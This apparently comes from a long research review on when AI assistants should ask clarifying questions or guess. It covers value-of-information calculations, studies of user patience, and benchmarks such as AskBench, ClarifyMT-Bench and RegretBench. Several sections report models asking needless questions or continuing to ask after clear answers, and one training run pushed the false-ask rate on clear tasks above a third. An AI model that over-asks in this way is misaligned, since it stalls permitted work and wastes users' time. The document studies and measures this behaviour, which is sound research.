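What people say about being asked questions only partly matches what they do. Half of the shoppers in the 2020 study said afterwards that they would answer 6 to 10 questions. The median number answered was 7, but the range was 2 to 48. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 81% of the people who answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final reply more, yet their ratings of trust in the assistant were not significantly different from those of people who answered none. Of the 180 participants, 143 said that they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI, but together the participants accepted almost half of the faulty replies unchanged.

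Preferences stated after a short session are especially hard to apply to everyday use. Sayres and colleagues asked people which of two health assistants they preferred after a few minutes with each, but most assistants have to keep their users for months. Someone who enjoys being asked about their headaches once may feel differently about an assistant that asks questions every time they look up a pharmacy's opening hours.

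Paid participants also rarely quit, so these experiments are weak evidence about abandonment. The shoppers could stop answering, but most had little else to do on the page. People on question-and-answer sites such as StackExchange are free to leave. *Conversational Information Seeking* describes a study of these sites that sorted clarifying questions by whether the original poster answered, someone else did, or nobody did. A question could have gone unanswered because the poster lost patience, solved the problem or never saw the question, and an assistant's log would be ambiguous in the same way.

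### Whether there is a tolerable number

None of these studies supports a particular limit for developers to set, such as three questions per task, because none varied the number of questions while keeping their quality the same. Zheng and colleagues always used two questions. The health assistant's instruction to ask between four and ten was a design choice. The shoppers' averages depended on how quickly the system found the product. People asking about a pharmacy's opening hours would also surely give up sooner than people looking for a product to buy.

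The closest figure to a limit is the 6 to 10 questions that half the shoppers said they would answer. It applies to yes-or-no questions that take a few seconds each, answered by people already at the screen. It is no guide to how many questions an agent can ask when its user has gone to a meeting, since even one needless question might hold up the work all afternoon.

The shopping experiment better supports a different idea, that people keep answering while they can see the questions bringing them closer to what they want. When the system used correct answers and found products quickly, 21% of people stopped because of tiredness or irrelevant questions. When it used their own answers and took longer, 56% did. The comparison doesn't prove the idea, because the two versions differed in the number of questions as well as in how well the system used the replies. But it suggests that limiting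 the number of questions would be a rough substitute for asking better ones.

### The patience of simulated users

Developers who train and test assistants with simulated users have to decide how patient those users are. Some make them lose patience after a few questions, which may teach a model to ask less, but the cut-off is the developer's assumption. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an assistant weighs the burden of answering against how well it represents the user's preferences. Such a model can show how the best number of questions changes as the burden grows, but not how large the burden is for real people.

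Simulated people may not be much help in finding out how many questions real people will put up with. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) repeated published studies of assistants with characters played by a language model. One was a week-long study in people's homes of when a smart speaker should start a conversation, and the simulated residents agreed to talk at different rates from the real ones. The paper suggests that a simulation might also need to represent people's thoughts and feelings to explain why they respond or don't.

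Earlier tests used simulated shoppers, on the assumption that people would answer as many questions as a system could generate and always answer correctly. Researchers began the 2020 shopping study because they disputed this. Some of their participants gave up before they found the product, and between 12% and 17% of the answers were wrong.

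## When a question is worth more than a guess

Answering a question takes the user's time, and so does correcting a wrong guess. An assistant that can estimate how many minutes each would take can work out whether asking or guessing is likely to take less of the user's time.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to translate a leaflet into Portuguese without saying whether it is for Brazil or Portugal. The assistant gives Brazil a probability of 0.8. After a wrong guess, the user has to ask for another version and check it, which takes 10 minutes. Answering a question takes 1 minute. The calculation has four steps:

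1. Find the best guess and its expected loss. A Brazilian translation has a 20% chance of being wrong, so it costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average. A European one would cost 8.
2. Find the expected loss after hearing the answer. The user knows which country the leaflet is for, so no loss remains.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The result, 2 minutes, is the *value of the question*.
4. Compare the value with the cost of asking. Two minutes is more than one, so the assistant should ask.

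If the assistant gives Brazil a probability of 0.95, guessing wastes half a minute on average (0.05 × 10 minutes). Asking takes a minute, so the assistant should guess. The two options break even at 0.9, where the chance of a wrong guess (10%) equals the time it takes to ask divided by the time it takes to redo the work.

In general, write $p_i$ for the probability of reading $i$, $L(a,i)$ for the loss from action $a$ when the user meant $i$, and $y$ for a possible answer. The assistant should ask when

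$$\min_a \sum_i p_i L(a,i) \;-\; \sum_y P(y)\,\min_a \sum_i P(i \mid y)\, L(a,i) \;>\; \text{cost of asking}.$$

In the second term, the assistant can choose a different action for each answer, and all of the question's value comes from being able to do so. A question therefore has no value if no answer would change the assistant's action, though *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that asking it may still be polite.

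*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a free answer never makes the expected result worse, because the assistant can always do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that asking changes only what the assistant knows. If the last table at a restaurant goes to someone else while the assistant waits for a reply, the assistant has lost an option, and that loss should count against asking.

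A question's value also differs from the amount of uncertainty it removes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, an assistant that uses a language model to list possible meanings of a request, simulate the user's answers and score the replies that would follow. They compared it with a version that preferred questions that reduced uncertainty. On ambiguous factual queries, with the most generous allowance for long messages, the uncertainty version asked 9.1 questions per query and scored 0.536 out of 1 for correctness. REVOIR scored slightly higher, at 0.553, while asking only 5.6 questions per query.

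### When the assistant can look it up

Now suppose the client's address is in a file the assistant can open, and opening it holds up the user for 10 seconds.

| | Brazil has probability 0.8 | Brazil has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Ask | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Look it up | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

The lookup is the best choice in both columns. It removes the whole expected loss, so asking a question afterwards would add nothing. Guessing is better than looking only when the assistant is more than about 98% sure.

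A lookup can also fail. If the file gives the country only 70% of the time, the assistant should still open it first. It would spend 10 seconds looking and, in the other 30% of cases, a minute asking, for an average of 28 seconds instead of 60. If the file gave the country only 10% of the time, opening it would take 10 seconds and save an average of 6 seconds of asking, so the assistant should ask straight away. For the same reason, an agent needn't read years of email to find a template.

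### Several questions together

Two questions together can be worth less than the sum of their separate values. "Which country is the leaflet for?" and "Which of your offices ordered it?" might each be worth 2 minutes, but if either answer is enough to settle the matter, the pair is also worth only 2 minutes.

Two questions can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose an agent arranging a party needs to hire lights only if the party is outdoors and goes on after dark. Each has a probability of 0.3, independently of the other. Hiring lights needlessly wastes 30 minutes, and lacking them when they're needed wastes 60. With no information, the agent shouldn't hire them, and its expected loss is 0.09 × 60 = 5.4 minutes. If it learns only that the party is outdoors, the chance of needing lights rises to 30%. Not hiring them then loses 18 minutes on average and hiring them loses 21,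 so the agent still shouldn't hire them. Either answer alone is worth nothing because it wouldn't change the decision, but both together save 5.4 minutes on average.

An agent that values questions one at a time would ask neither of two questions that are useful only together. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limit in REVOIR, which looks only one question ahead.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured how the value of a missing fact depends on what else an agent knows. In 43 planning tasks, an operator held facts missing from the agent's records. Software calculated each fact's value as the smallest worst-case loss the agent could achieve without knowing whether the fact held. Loss ran from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan nobody could carry out. In a task about door-to-door rides, one vehicle's early return time was worth 0.353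 to an agent that knew only the records, but 0.007 to one that knew all the other missing facts. A 25-minute limit on rides was worth 0 by itself and 0.141 once the agent knew the rest.

The models in the test were poor at finding the facts that mattered. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, compared with 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't.

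Grouping questions into one message also reduces interruptions. A question belongs in the message if the value it adds to the group outweighs the extra time the user needs to reply. In the party example, the agent should ask a user at the keyboard one question at a time, because 70% of the time the first answer is "indoors", which makes the second question needless. If the user is about to go into a meeting, the agent should send both questions together.

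### Wrong answers and "not sure"

Suppose users give the wrong country 15% of the time. The assistant that gave Brazil a probability of 0.8 would still do best to follow the answer, but it would now lose 1.5 minutes on average. Without the question, the expected loss is 2 minutes, so asking saves only half a minute, which is too little to justify the question. Asking is worthwhile only if users are wrong less than 10% of the time. If they are wrong more often than the guess is, their answer should not change what the assistant does.

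The shoppers described earlier got 12% to 17% of their answers wrong. That would be too many here, but people are probably better at saying who their own leaflet is for than at remembering a product description.

A question's value falls in proportion to how often users reply "not sure". If that happens 40% of the time and the reply gives no hint either way, the question's value is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 minutes, so it is barely worth asking. At 50% it breaks even.

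Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user who dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR's estimates of what its questions were worth did not account for such replies. When the conversation ended with its first attempt, it still gave the most correct answers of the methods compared.

### Guesses the user can correct

An assistant can translate the leaflet into Brazilian Portuguese and say so in the first line. A user who wanted European Portuguese might lose 2 minutes if they notice at once, or 10 if they notice after checking the whole leaflet. If users catch a stated assumption at once 90% of the time, a wrong guess wastes 2.8 minutes on average. With a 20% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 34 seconds, less than the minute a question takes. If the assistant doesn't state the assumption and users catch it at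 once only half the time, the expected loss is 72 seconds, so asking is better.

Corrections can take longer than this. In 79 sessions where people played the operator, Tang and colleagues found that 43% of replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to fix it. The agent then has to ask anyway or guess again.

REVOIR accounts for possible user corrections when it estimates the value of acting. In tests with a small Llama model, letting the simulated user correct answers cut the number of questions per query from 1.9 to 1.0 at the strictest limit on message length, and from 5.6 to 2.6 at the loosest. Answers were also slightly more accurate. The total number of questions and corrections fell at every limit except the strictest, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

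### From LookOut to language models

Software designers were deciding when a program should ask and when it should guess long before conversational language models existed. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft system that read emails as the user opened them and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something and, depending on the estimate, opened the calendar, asked whether to open it, or did nothing.

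Horvitz gave each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and chose the option with the highest expected utility. These invented utilities show how it works:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If there is a 50% chance that the user wants the calendar, opening it has an expected utility of 0.5, doing nothing 0.6 and asking 0.75. Comparing the options at every probability shows that LookOut should do nothing below 33%, ask between 33% and 78%, and open the calendar above 78%. These thresholds vary with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone deep in other work, so LookOut needs a higher probability before opening it.

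Horvitz also recommended making wrong guesses cheaper. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week.

His method directly assigns a utility to asking, whereas the rule at the start of this section calculates that utility from what the assistant would do after each answer. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this older calculation to language models and takes it from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which covers when an experiment is worth its cost.

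### How people make the choice

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people weigh uncertainty against cost in a similar way. In their first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list every drink, list only one category (such as soft drinks), or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had either four or eight drinks, and the customer was either equally likely to want each category or almost certain to want a particular one.

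The table compares high with low uncertainty. A positive coefficient means people chose the reply more often when they were less certain, and an interval that excludes 0 indicates a credible effect.

| Reply | Coefficient | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asking, with eight drinks | 1.58 | 0.75 to 2.48 |
| Asking, with four drinks | −0.21 | −0.99 to 0.58 |
| Listing everything, with eight drinks | 0.99 | −0.32 to 2.66 |
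| Listing everything, with four drinks | 2.00 | 0.87 to 3.74 |

Uncertainty made people ask more when the full list was long. They were more likely to recite the list when it was short. The researchers had also predicted that uncertainty would not affect how often people listed all eight drinks, but the interval for that estimate is too wide to rule out a large effect.

Their model uses *expected regret*, the average gap between the result of the best available reply and the result that full information would allow. This gap is the value of a question that settles everything. A reply that suits the customer scores 1, a list of the wrong category scores 0, and a complete list scores 1 minus a penalty for its length. The researchers estimated from people's choices that the penalty was 0.32 for eight drinks and 0.11 for four. They also estimated how likely people thought it was that the customer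 wanted the less likely category, at 0.49 in the less certain condition and 0.17 in the other.

The probability of asking rises with the regret $R$:

$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3.6\,(R - 0.18)}}$$

With eight drinks and high uncertainty, the best reply is the complete list, with a regret of 0.32, and the formula gives a 62% chance of asking. With eight drinks and low uncertainty, the best reply is the likelier category, with a regret of 0.17 and a 49% chance of asking. With four drinks, the best reply is the complete list at either level of uncertainty, with a regret of 0.11 and a 44% chance of asking.

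The model matched how often people asked, and it fitted the data significantly better than versions that ignored uncertainty or the length of the list. It was less accurate about their other replies, partly because people tended to choose whichever category the story mentioned last. Its curve is also shallow, so it predicts that people would ask about a third of the time even with nothing at stake, a case the experiment did not include.

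The second experiment used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. The analysis covered 118 people, who rated how likely they were to take each action on a scale from 0 to 100. In some scenarios a mistake was trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it was serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

Ratings for asking rose by 19.9 points when a second possibility appeared and did not change credibly with a third (0.03 points). This fits a threshold, since a question worth asking with two cabinets is still worth asking with three. Ratings for acting without asking fell by 25.9 points with the second possibility and by another 7.9 with the third, though some of this fall may come from people dividing their rating among more cabinets.

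The seriousness of a mistake had a smaller effect. Serious consequences raised the ratings for asking by 4.5 points and lowered those for acting by 6.6. The stories may not have made the consequences feel real, but the result gives little reason to think people adjust their questions closely to the stakes. The experiments also did not vary how burdensome it was to ask, so they tested only half of the trade-off.

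### Where the numbers are hard to get

The rule depends on probabilities, and a model's estimates of them may be wrong. If the translation assistant is overconfident, and puts its chance of being right at 95% when it is 80%, it will guess and lose 2 minutes on average, when a question would have taken 1. If it is underconfident, and puts its chance at 80% when it is 95%, it will ask a needless question that takes 1 minute, when guessing would have lost only half a minute on average.

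Dong and colleagues found that models' probabilities were reasonably accurate in an animal-guessing game and less so in medical diagnosis. They gave 1 point for a correct animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis, and deducted a fixed amount for each question. When they deducted 0.05 points per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash using the rule scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best of the alternatives they had tuned. When they deducted 0.20, it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 it would have scored by never asking. With accurate probabilities, the rule should on average do at least as well as never asking, so the model was probably overestimating the value of its questions.

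The worst-case calculation used by Tang and colleagues needs no probabilities, but assistants that used it to decide when to ask would ask too much. In the worst case, a guess leads to a wrong translation, which is always worse than asking a question, so an assistant that was 99.9% sure Brazil was the right guess would still ask.

The burden of a question also varies between users. The 1-minute question suits someone at the keyboard. If the user is in a meeting and the work has to wait half an hour, the delay is worse than redoing the translation, and the assistant should guess even at a probability of 0.5. Dong and colleagues describe applying the same penalty to every question as a simplification, though a tenth question probably annoys people more than the first. Horvitz let users set LookOut's utilities or thresholds, which avoids estimating the burden on each user but requires users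 to know their preferences in advance.

Irreversible errors are the hardest to include in the calculation. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure which of two customer databases the user wants it to delete, and deleting the wrong one would destroy 100,000 minutes of work. The expected loss is 100 minutes, so it should ask. At 99.999% the expected loss is 1 minute and the decision is a toss-up, but no one can check whether a model's estimate is that accurate. Tsvilodub and colleagues make a related point about their own model, that there is no obvious common scale for comparing an overlong answer with a broken door. A developer may do better to change the action than to refine the estimate. If the agent backs up the database before deleting it, a mistake wastes only the few minutes it takes to restore, and the ordinary calculation works again.

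## Scoring needless questions and needless guesses together

The value of a single question depends on estimates that a model may get wrong, so a developer also has to test how well an assistant decides when to ask, over many requests. In an invented example, two assistants handle the same 1,000 requests. A question is worth asking on 100 of them, and the other 900 are clear. Assistant A asks on 80% of the requests that need a question and on 20% of the clear ones. Assistant B asks on 40% and 2%, respectively. Neither asks more than one question per request.

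| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed questions | 80 | 40 |
| Needless questions | 180 | 18 |
| All questions | 260 | 58 |
| Needless guesses | 20 | 60 |

Suppose also that half of the needless guesses turn out wrong and that everything else goes well. Answering a question takes the user 1 minute, and correcting a wrong guess takes 20. A's user then loses 460 minutes (260 answering questions and 200 correcting mistakes), and B's user loses 658. Under the best possible policy, the assistant would ask only the 100 needed questions, and the user would lose 100 minutes. *Regret* is the loss under an assistant's policy minus the loss under the best one.

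| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask rate | Requests with a question ÷ all requests | 26% | 5.8% |
| False-ask rate | Clear requests with a question ÷ all clear requests | 20% | 2% |
| Needless share | Needless questions ÷ all questions | 69% | 31% |
| Gain per question | Extra tasks done correctly because of asking ÷ all questions | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Regret | Minutes lost − minutes lost under the best policy | 360 | 558 |

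B looks better on the false-ask rate, the needless share and gain per question, yet it wastes more of its user's time.

The ask rate doesn't measure whether the assistant asked about the right requests. An assistant that asked questions on 260 randomly chosen requests would have the same ask rate as A but would ask about only about 26 of the 100 that need a question. The false-ask rate and the needless share both ignore needless guesses, so an assistant that never asks has a perfect false-ask rate. A low false-ask rate can also be misleading. B asks on only 2% of clear requests, but clear requests are so common that nearly a third of its questions are needless.

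Gain per question, which Pu and colleagues report for LHAW, favours assistants that ask very little. An assistant that asked one needed question in 100 requests and guessed on the rest would score 0.5, the highest possible score here. The measure can also fall while results improve. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) made agents that write database queries ask more questions than they would have chosen to. When told to ask ten, they asked on average 4.8 questions about real ambiguities, 2.9 about details that were not critical and 1.8 that the user could not answer. Asking more improved the queries, but each further question helped less.

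Regret covers both errors, but it depends on how many minutes the developer assigns to each. If a wrong guess takes 8 minutes to correct instead of 20, A's regret is 240 minutes and B's is 198. The two assistants have equal regret at about 10 minutes. The developer also needs the count of each error, because the same regret can come from either one.

### How an even split flatters the assistant that asks more

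Test sets often contain equal numbers of clear and underspecified requests. If the 1,000 requests included 500 of each, A would ask 400 needed questions and 100 needless ones. Needless questions would make up 20% of A's questions instead of 69%, and 5% of B's instead of 31%, although both would behave as before.

Let $p$ be the share of requests that need a question, $h$ the ask rate on those requests and $f$ the false-ask rate. Then

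$$\text{needless share} = \frac{(1-p)f}{ph + (1-p)f}.$$

A developer can measure $h$ and $f$ on an evenly split test, estimate $p$ from a sample of real requests, and calculate what share of the questions users see would be needless. If only 2% of real requests needed a question, 92% of A's questions would be needless.

The share of correct decisions has the same problem. On the original 1,000 requests, A makes the right choice 80% of the time and B 92%, while an assistant that never asks would score 90%. On the even split, A still scores 80% but B drops to 69%. *CLEAT* reports that its agent asked on 85.6% of vague tasks and made the right choice on 83.95% of vague and clear tasks together. Without the number of clear tasks, readers cannot work out from these two figures how often the agent asked needlessly.

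### Building a test that catches both errors

The test needs some requests where the assistant should ask a question and others where it shouldn't, and they should otherwise be as similar as possible. One way to do this is to write several versions of each task, which could mean four for the restaurant booking.

| What the assistant has to go on | Right action | Error this version catches |
|---|---|---|
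| The request says there will be six guests | Book | A needless question |
| Friday's calendar entry names the guests | Open the calendar and book | Asking before looking |
| Only the user knows the number | Ask | A needless guess |
| The user has booked for two every Friday since spring | Book for two and say so | Asking about a safe assumption |

A test with only the first and third versions would give full marks to an assistant that asks whenever the request omits a detail, even if it never opens the calendar.

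In the fourth version, the simulated user should want a table for two almost every time. Treating rare readings as if they were common made clarification look almost twice as useful in an experiment by Zhang and Choi. They gave GPT-3 factual questions with several readings and compared its answers with and without a clarification. When every reading counted equally, clarification raised accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they used the answer that people had originally recorded for each question, which was more often the common reading, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%.

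The simulated user should follow a fixed rule, like the strict one that Trinh and colleagues use. It should never volunteer the number of guests, because that would hide the assistant's failure to ask.

The developer should record whether the assistant asked, stated an assumption or guessed silently, as *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* does. A test that records only whether the assistant asked would score a stated assumption, such as "I've booked for two, as usual", the same as a silent booking.

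Scoring the final result shows whether the questions helped. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave coding agents the same 500 software issues in three forms: in full, as a summary, and as a summary with a simulated user who had the full text. The gap between results on the first two forms shows how much the missing details matter, and results on the third show how much of that loss agents recover by asking. But agents with the full issue could not ask questions, so the comparison cannot detect needless ones. To count those, a developer also has to let the assistant ask questions when it has the full issue.

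Trinh and colleagues score questions with Ask-F1, which combines *precision* (the share of questions that address a real gap) with *recall* (the share of gaps that the agent's questions close). It is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to close four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%.

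An agent with a higher Ask-F1 can still complete fewer tasks. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 35.6% on Ask-F1 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29.9%, but Claude completed 9.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 only 1.3%. When given all the information, the two completed about the same number. Claude asked more questions that closed no gap, but it also closed more gaps, and an agent in this test must close every gap to complete a task. Ask-F1 also gives a needless question the same weight as a missed one, so in the 1,000-request example B scores higher, 0.51 to 0.44, even if each wrong guess takes the user 20 minutes to fix.

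### Giving every system the same number of questions

Zhang and Choi's framework divides clarification into three steps: deciding whether to ask, writing the question, and using the user's answer to respond. It tests only the first. A separate model, which can see the possible readings of each request, writes the questions and answers, so the tested assistant's skill at wording questions does not affect its score.

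Each system gets clarifications for the same share of requests and chooses which requests to clarify. Its score is the improvement in its final answers as a percentage of the improvement from clarifying every request. A system that chose 10% of requests at random would score about 10%. On factual questions with GPT-3, the best methods scored 17% when clarifying 10% of requests and 49% when clarifying 30%. Some methods did worse than random, and on one task with a small Llama 2 model, some clarifications made the answers worse.

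One of the methods, INTENT-SIM, estimates how much users would disagree about what a request means:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It generates ten possible user answers.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The method calculates the *entropy* of the groups, which is higher when the answers are more evenly divided.

When asked how many Grammy awards Whitney Houston has, the model wrote a question about whether the user meant awards or nominations, and 80% of the simulated answers were "awards". For a sentence about something "on the trunk", 60% of the simulated answers meant a car's storage compartment and 40% meant a large box. INTENT-SIM would ask about the trunk first because the answers about it have higher entropy (0.67, compared with 0.50 for the Grammy question, using natural logarithms).

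Zhang and Choi also measured how reliably each method ranked requests that would benefit from clarification above those that wouldn't. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. INTENT-SIM had the highest score in four of six combinations of task and model, but its best score was only 0.628. The models are old, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants, but the comparison method still works.

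Zhang and Choi's translation test includes, as controls, some sentences that have only one possible translation. A system wastes a question when it asks about one of these, or about an ambiguous request that the model would have got right anyway. However, the framework sets how often each system asks, so it cannot show that Assistant A would ask 260 questions if the rate were not fixed.

### Testing whether a model stops asking

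An assistant can also over-ask by continuing to ask questions after it has its answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,020 ambiguous requests. Each was continued in six ways, depending on how a simulated user replied to the first question, for a total of 6,120 conversations. The model should answer the request after a precise reply or a refusal to say more, and ask again after a vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong reply.

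The table shows the share of correct choices after the user's first reply, for four of the ten models and for a hypothetical model that always asks. The third column averages the shares for the four kinds of reply that call for another question.

| Model | After a precise reply | After a refusal | After the other four | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 35.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% |
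| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 14.5% | 92.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 39.0% | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6% | 72.9% | 44.5% | 57.9% |
| Always asks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 66.7% |

Claude asked another question after most of the precise replies, and Gemini did so after most of the refusals, in which the user declined to say more. These needless questions barely show in the overall score because four of the six kinds of reply call for a question. A model that always asked a question would outscore both Qwen 2.5 7B and OpenAI's o3, which scored 64.2%.

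Luo and colleagues conclude that models generally ask too little, especially later in a conversation. But every opening request in the test is ambiguous, so it does not show how often the models would ask about a clear one. A model's overall score can also improve while it gets worse at stopping its questions. Luo and colleagues built a system that tracks missing details and predicts how the user will behave. It raised Qwen's overall score from 57.9% to 88.0%, but Qwen's score after precise replies fell from 96.6% to 85.3%.

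### A training gain that came with needless questions

AskBench, the test in *When and What to Ask*, contains 800 questions adapted from existing tests of mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. In half of them, a language model has removed or blurred details. For example, a question about chest pain no longer mentions the patient's age, diabetes or high blood pressure. The other half contain false claims that the assistant has to correct. Each question comes with a list of the missing details or false claims. A judge model plays the user and marks the answers. The assistant must give its final answer by its third turn.

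The researchers trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for correct answers and for asking about items on a list of missing details, and penalized it for answering too soon or asking about anything not on the list. On questions with missing details, training raised its accuracy from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of conversations in which it obtained every listed detail before answering rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. The share in which it asked a needless question after obtaining them all rose from 0.3% to 3.0%.

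AskBench has no clear requests as controls, but the researchers also ran their models on IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks. The last column shows a second model, which they trained to correct false claims.

| | Before training | Trained on missing details | Trained on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked on vague tasks | 64.7% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Asked on clear tasks | 0% | 37.5% | 50% |

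By AskBench's own measures, the first model had hardly become more likely to ask needless questions, but on IN3 its false-ask rate rose from zero to more than a third. If it behaved the same way on the 1,000 requests in the example, it would ask 432 questions, 78% of them needless.

The size of the rise is uncertain. Every clear-task rate in the paper's IN3 results is a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests there were only eight clear tasks. If so, the trained model asked questions on three of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its false-ask rate runs from about 9% to 76%. The paper treats the change as a tendency to be cautious, which a developer could adjust to suit how many questions users will accept, but it does not test whether adjusting it would preserve the gain in accuracy.

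### Charging for the whole conversation

*One More Turn, Less Regret* scores whole conversations instead of separate decisions. Its test, RegretBench, has 6,664 ambiguous requests, each with a list of possible meanings. The simulated user has one of these in mind, and the model can ask up to five questions. The reward is 1 for identifying the right meaning and 0 otherwise, minus penalties. These cover the length of the model's messages, questions that don't help separate the meanings, and questions asked after the meaning is clear, among other things.

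To calculate regret, the researchers subtract the model's reward from that of a reference planner, a program given the possible meanings and the questions that would distinguish them. They then divide the regret by the extra reward the planner earns over answering immediately. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than answering immediately.

On factual questions, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the right meaning almost equally often, in 79.3% and 79.5% of conversations. GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 questions per conversation and had a regret of 0.58. Llama asked 2.1 and had a regret of 0.97, because its extra questions and longer conversations offset nearly all the benefit of asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest regret of any model, at 0.56.

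The penalty is based on the assistant's text, which is a poor measure of the burden on the user. K2-Think V2 asked about three times as many questions as Gemini but received about 33 times the penalty, probably because it wrote so much. Having to find a document to answer a short question may inconvenience a user more than skimming a long message.

The researchers also tested whether instructions could improve two models. One version added a warning against repeated questions and a sample conversation in which the assistant asks one specific question and then answers. The other explained when to ask and when to answer, with short examples of both.

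| Model and guidance | Questions per conversation | Right meaning | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, none | 1.07 | 71.1% | 0.746 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, sample conversation | 0.95 | 69.3% | 0.736 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, explanation | 1.01 | 71.5% | 0.710 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, none | 1.63 | 77.5% | 0.745 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, sample conversation | 1.07 | 77.0% | 0.740 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, explanation | 1.60 | 77.6% | 0.727 |

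The explanation worked slightly better than the sample conversation for both models, but all the improvements were small. The apparent fall in Llama's questions from 1.63 to 1.07 is probably an error. The number of questions, the charge and the penalty in that row are almost identical to those for Qwen without guidance, and don't add up to the reward the paper reports for Llama.

RegretBench has no clear requests as controls either. It includes only requests whose ambiguity is obvious from the wording and affects the answer, and it excludes those with one dominant meaning. For example, it leaves out "What is Neymar known for?" because almost everyone who asks that means the footballer. This filtering makes it a fairer test of whether a model can clarify, but removes the requests most likely to expose needless questions. The small gains from prompt guidance therefore don't show whether the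 same instructions would make a model ask more questions when a request is clear.

### Simulated users who are too helpful

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most of the general-purpose models that played the customer made the tasks easier by offering all the relevant information at the start, going along with the agent's mistakes and never becoming properly frustrated. Testing with such users hides needless guesses, because the agent gets the missing details without asking, and makes needless questions look harmless.

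RegretBench tested models with less helpful simulated users. When the user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.98 questions per conversation instead of 1.07. When the replies were sometimes contradictory, it asked 2.33, found the right meaning less often and had a regret of 0.999, almost the same as if it had answered at once. Llama 4 Maverick also asked more questions with these users, but found the right meaning nearly as often as with more helpful ones.

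*AM-Bench* avoids simulated users by not replying to questions. When an agent asks one, the benchmark replaces the result of that run with the agent's average result on the complete version of the task, as an estimate of what asking would have achieved. When the goal was missing, agents succeeded in 12.5% of runs, or an estimated 36.6% if their questions had been answered. This method makes agents easier to compare, but it assumes that every question obtains all the missing information, so an irrelevant question would get as much credit as the right one.

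### Judges that disagree about questions

Language models can judge final answers more consistently than questions. In AskBench, three models marked the same 50 conversations, and each pair agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 96% to 98% of cases. They agreed only 60% to 80% of the time on which missing details the assistant's earlier questions had covered. The needless share depends on this second kind of judgement, so small differences between assistants may come from the judge.

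Luo and colleagues compared a model's ratings of clarifying questions with people's and found a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be perfect. The model tended to avoid the very high and very low ratings that people gave more often. The two annotators who decided which of the test's items to keep also disagreed on some, with a kappa of 0.60.

Trinh and colleagues use one fixed judge model so that later tests apply the same standard. This makes results repeatable, but any mistakes the judge makes will also recur.

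### Deleted details that nobody needed

Most of these tests create underspecified requests by removing details from complete ones. The tester then knows the correct answer, but the deleted details may not matter. In AskBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the questions with missing details correctly, although it obtained every listed detail in only 12.4% of its conversations, so it must have answered at least four in ten correctly without some of the details it was supposed to ask for. The researchers checked 50 of these questions and found the list of missing details sound in 45, though some of the removed information was not essential. An assistant that asked for such a detail would get credit for a needless question.

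A request can also look complete after information is deleted from it. *AM-Bench* includes tasks that omit a rule about which data the agent may use, and then marks the agent down for breaking it. None of the agents succeeded on these tasks, even though they finished the work about as often as with complete instructions. An agent that sees no sign of a rule has little reason to ask about it, so the failures don't show that it judged the request badly.

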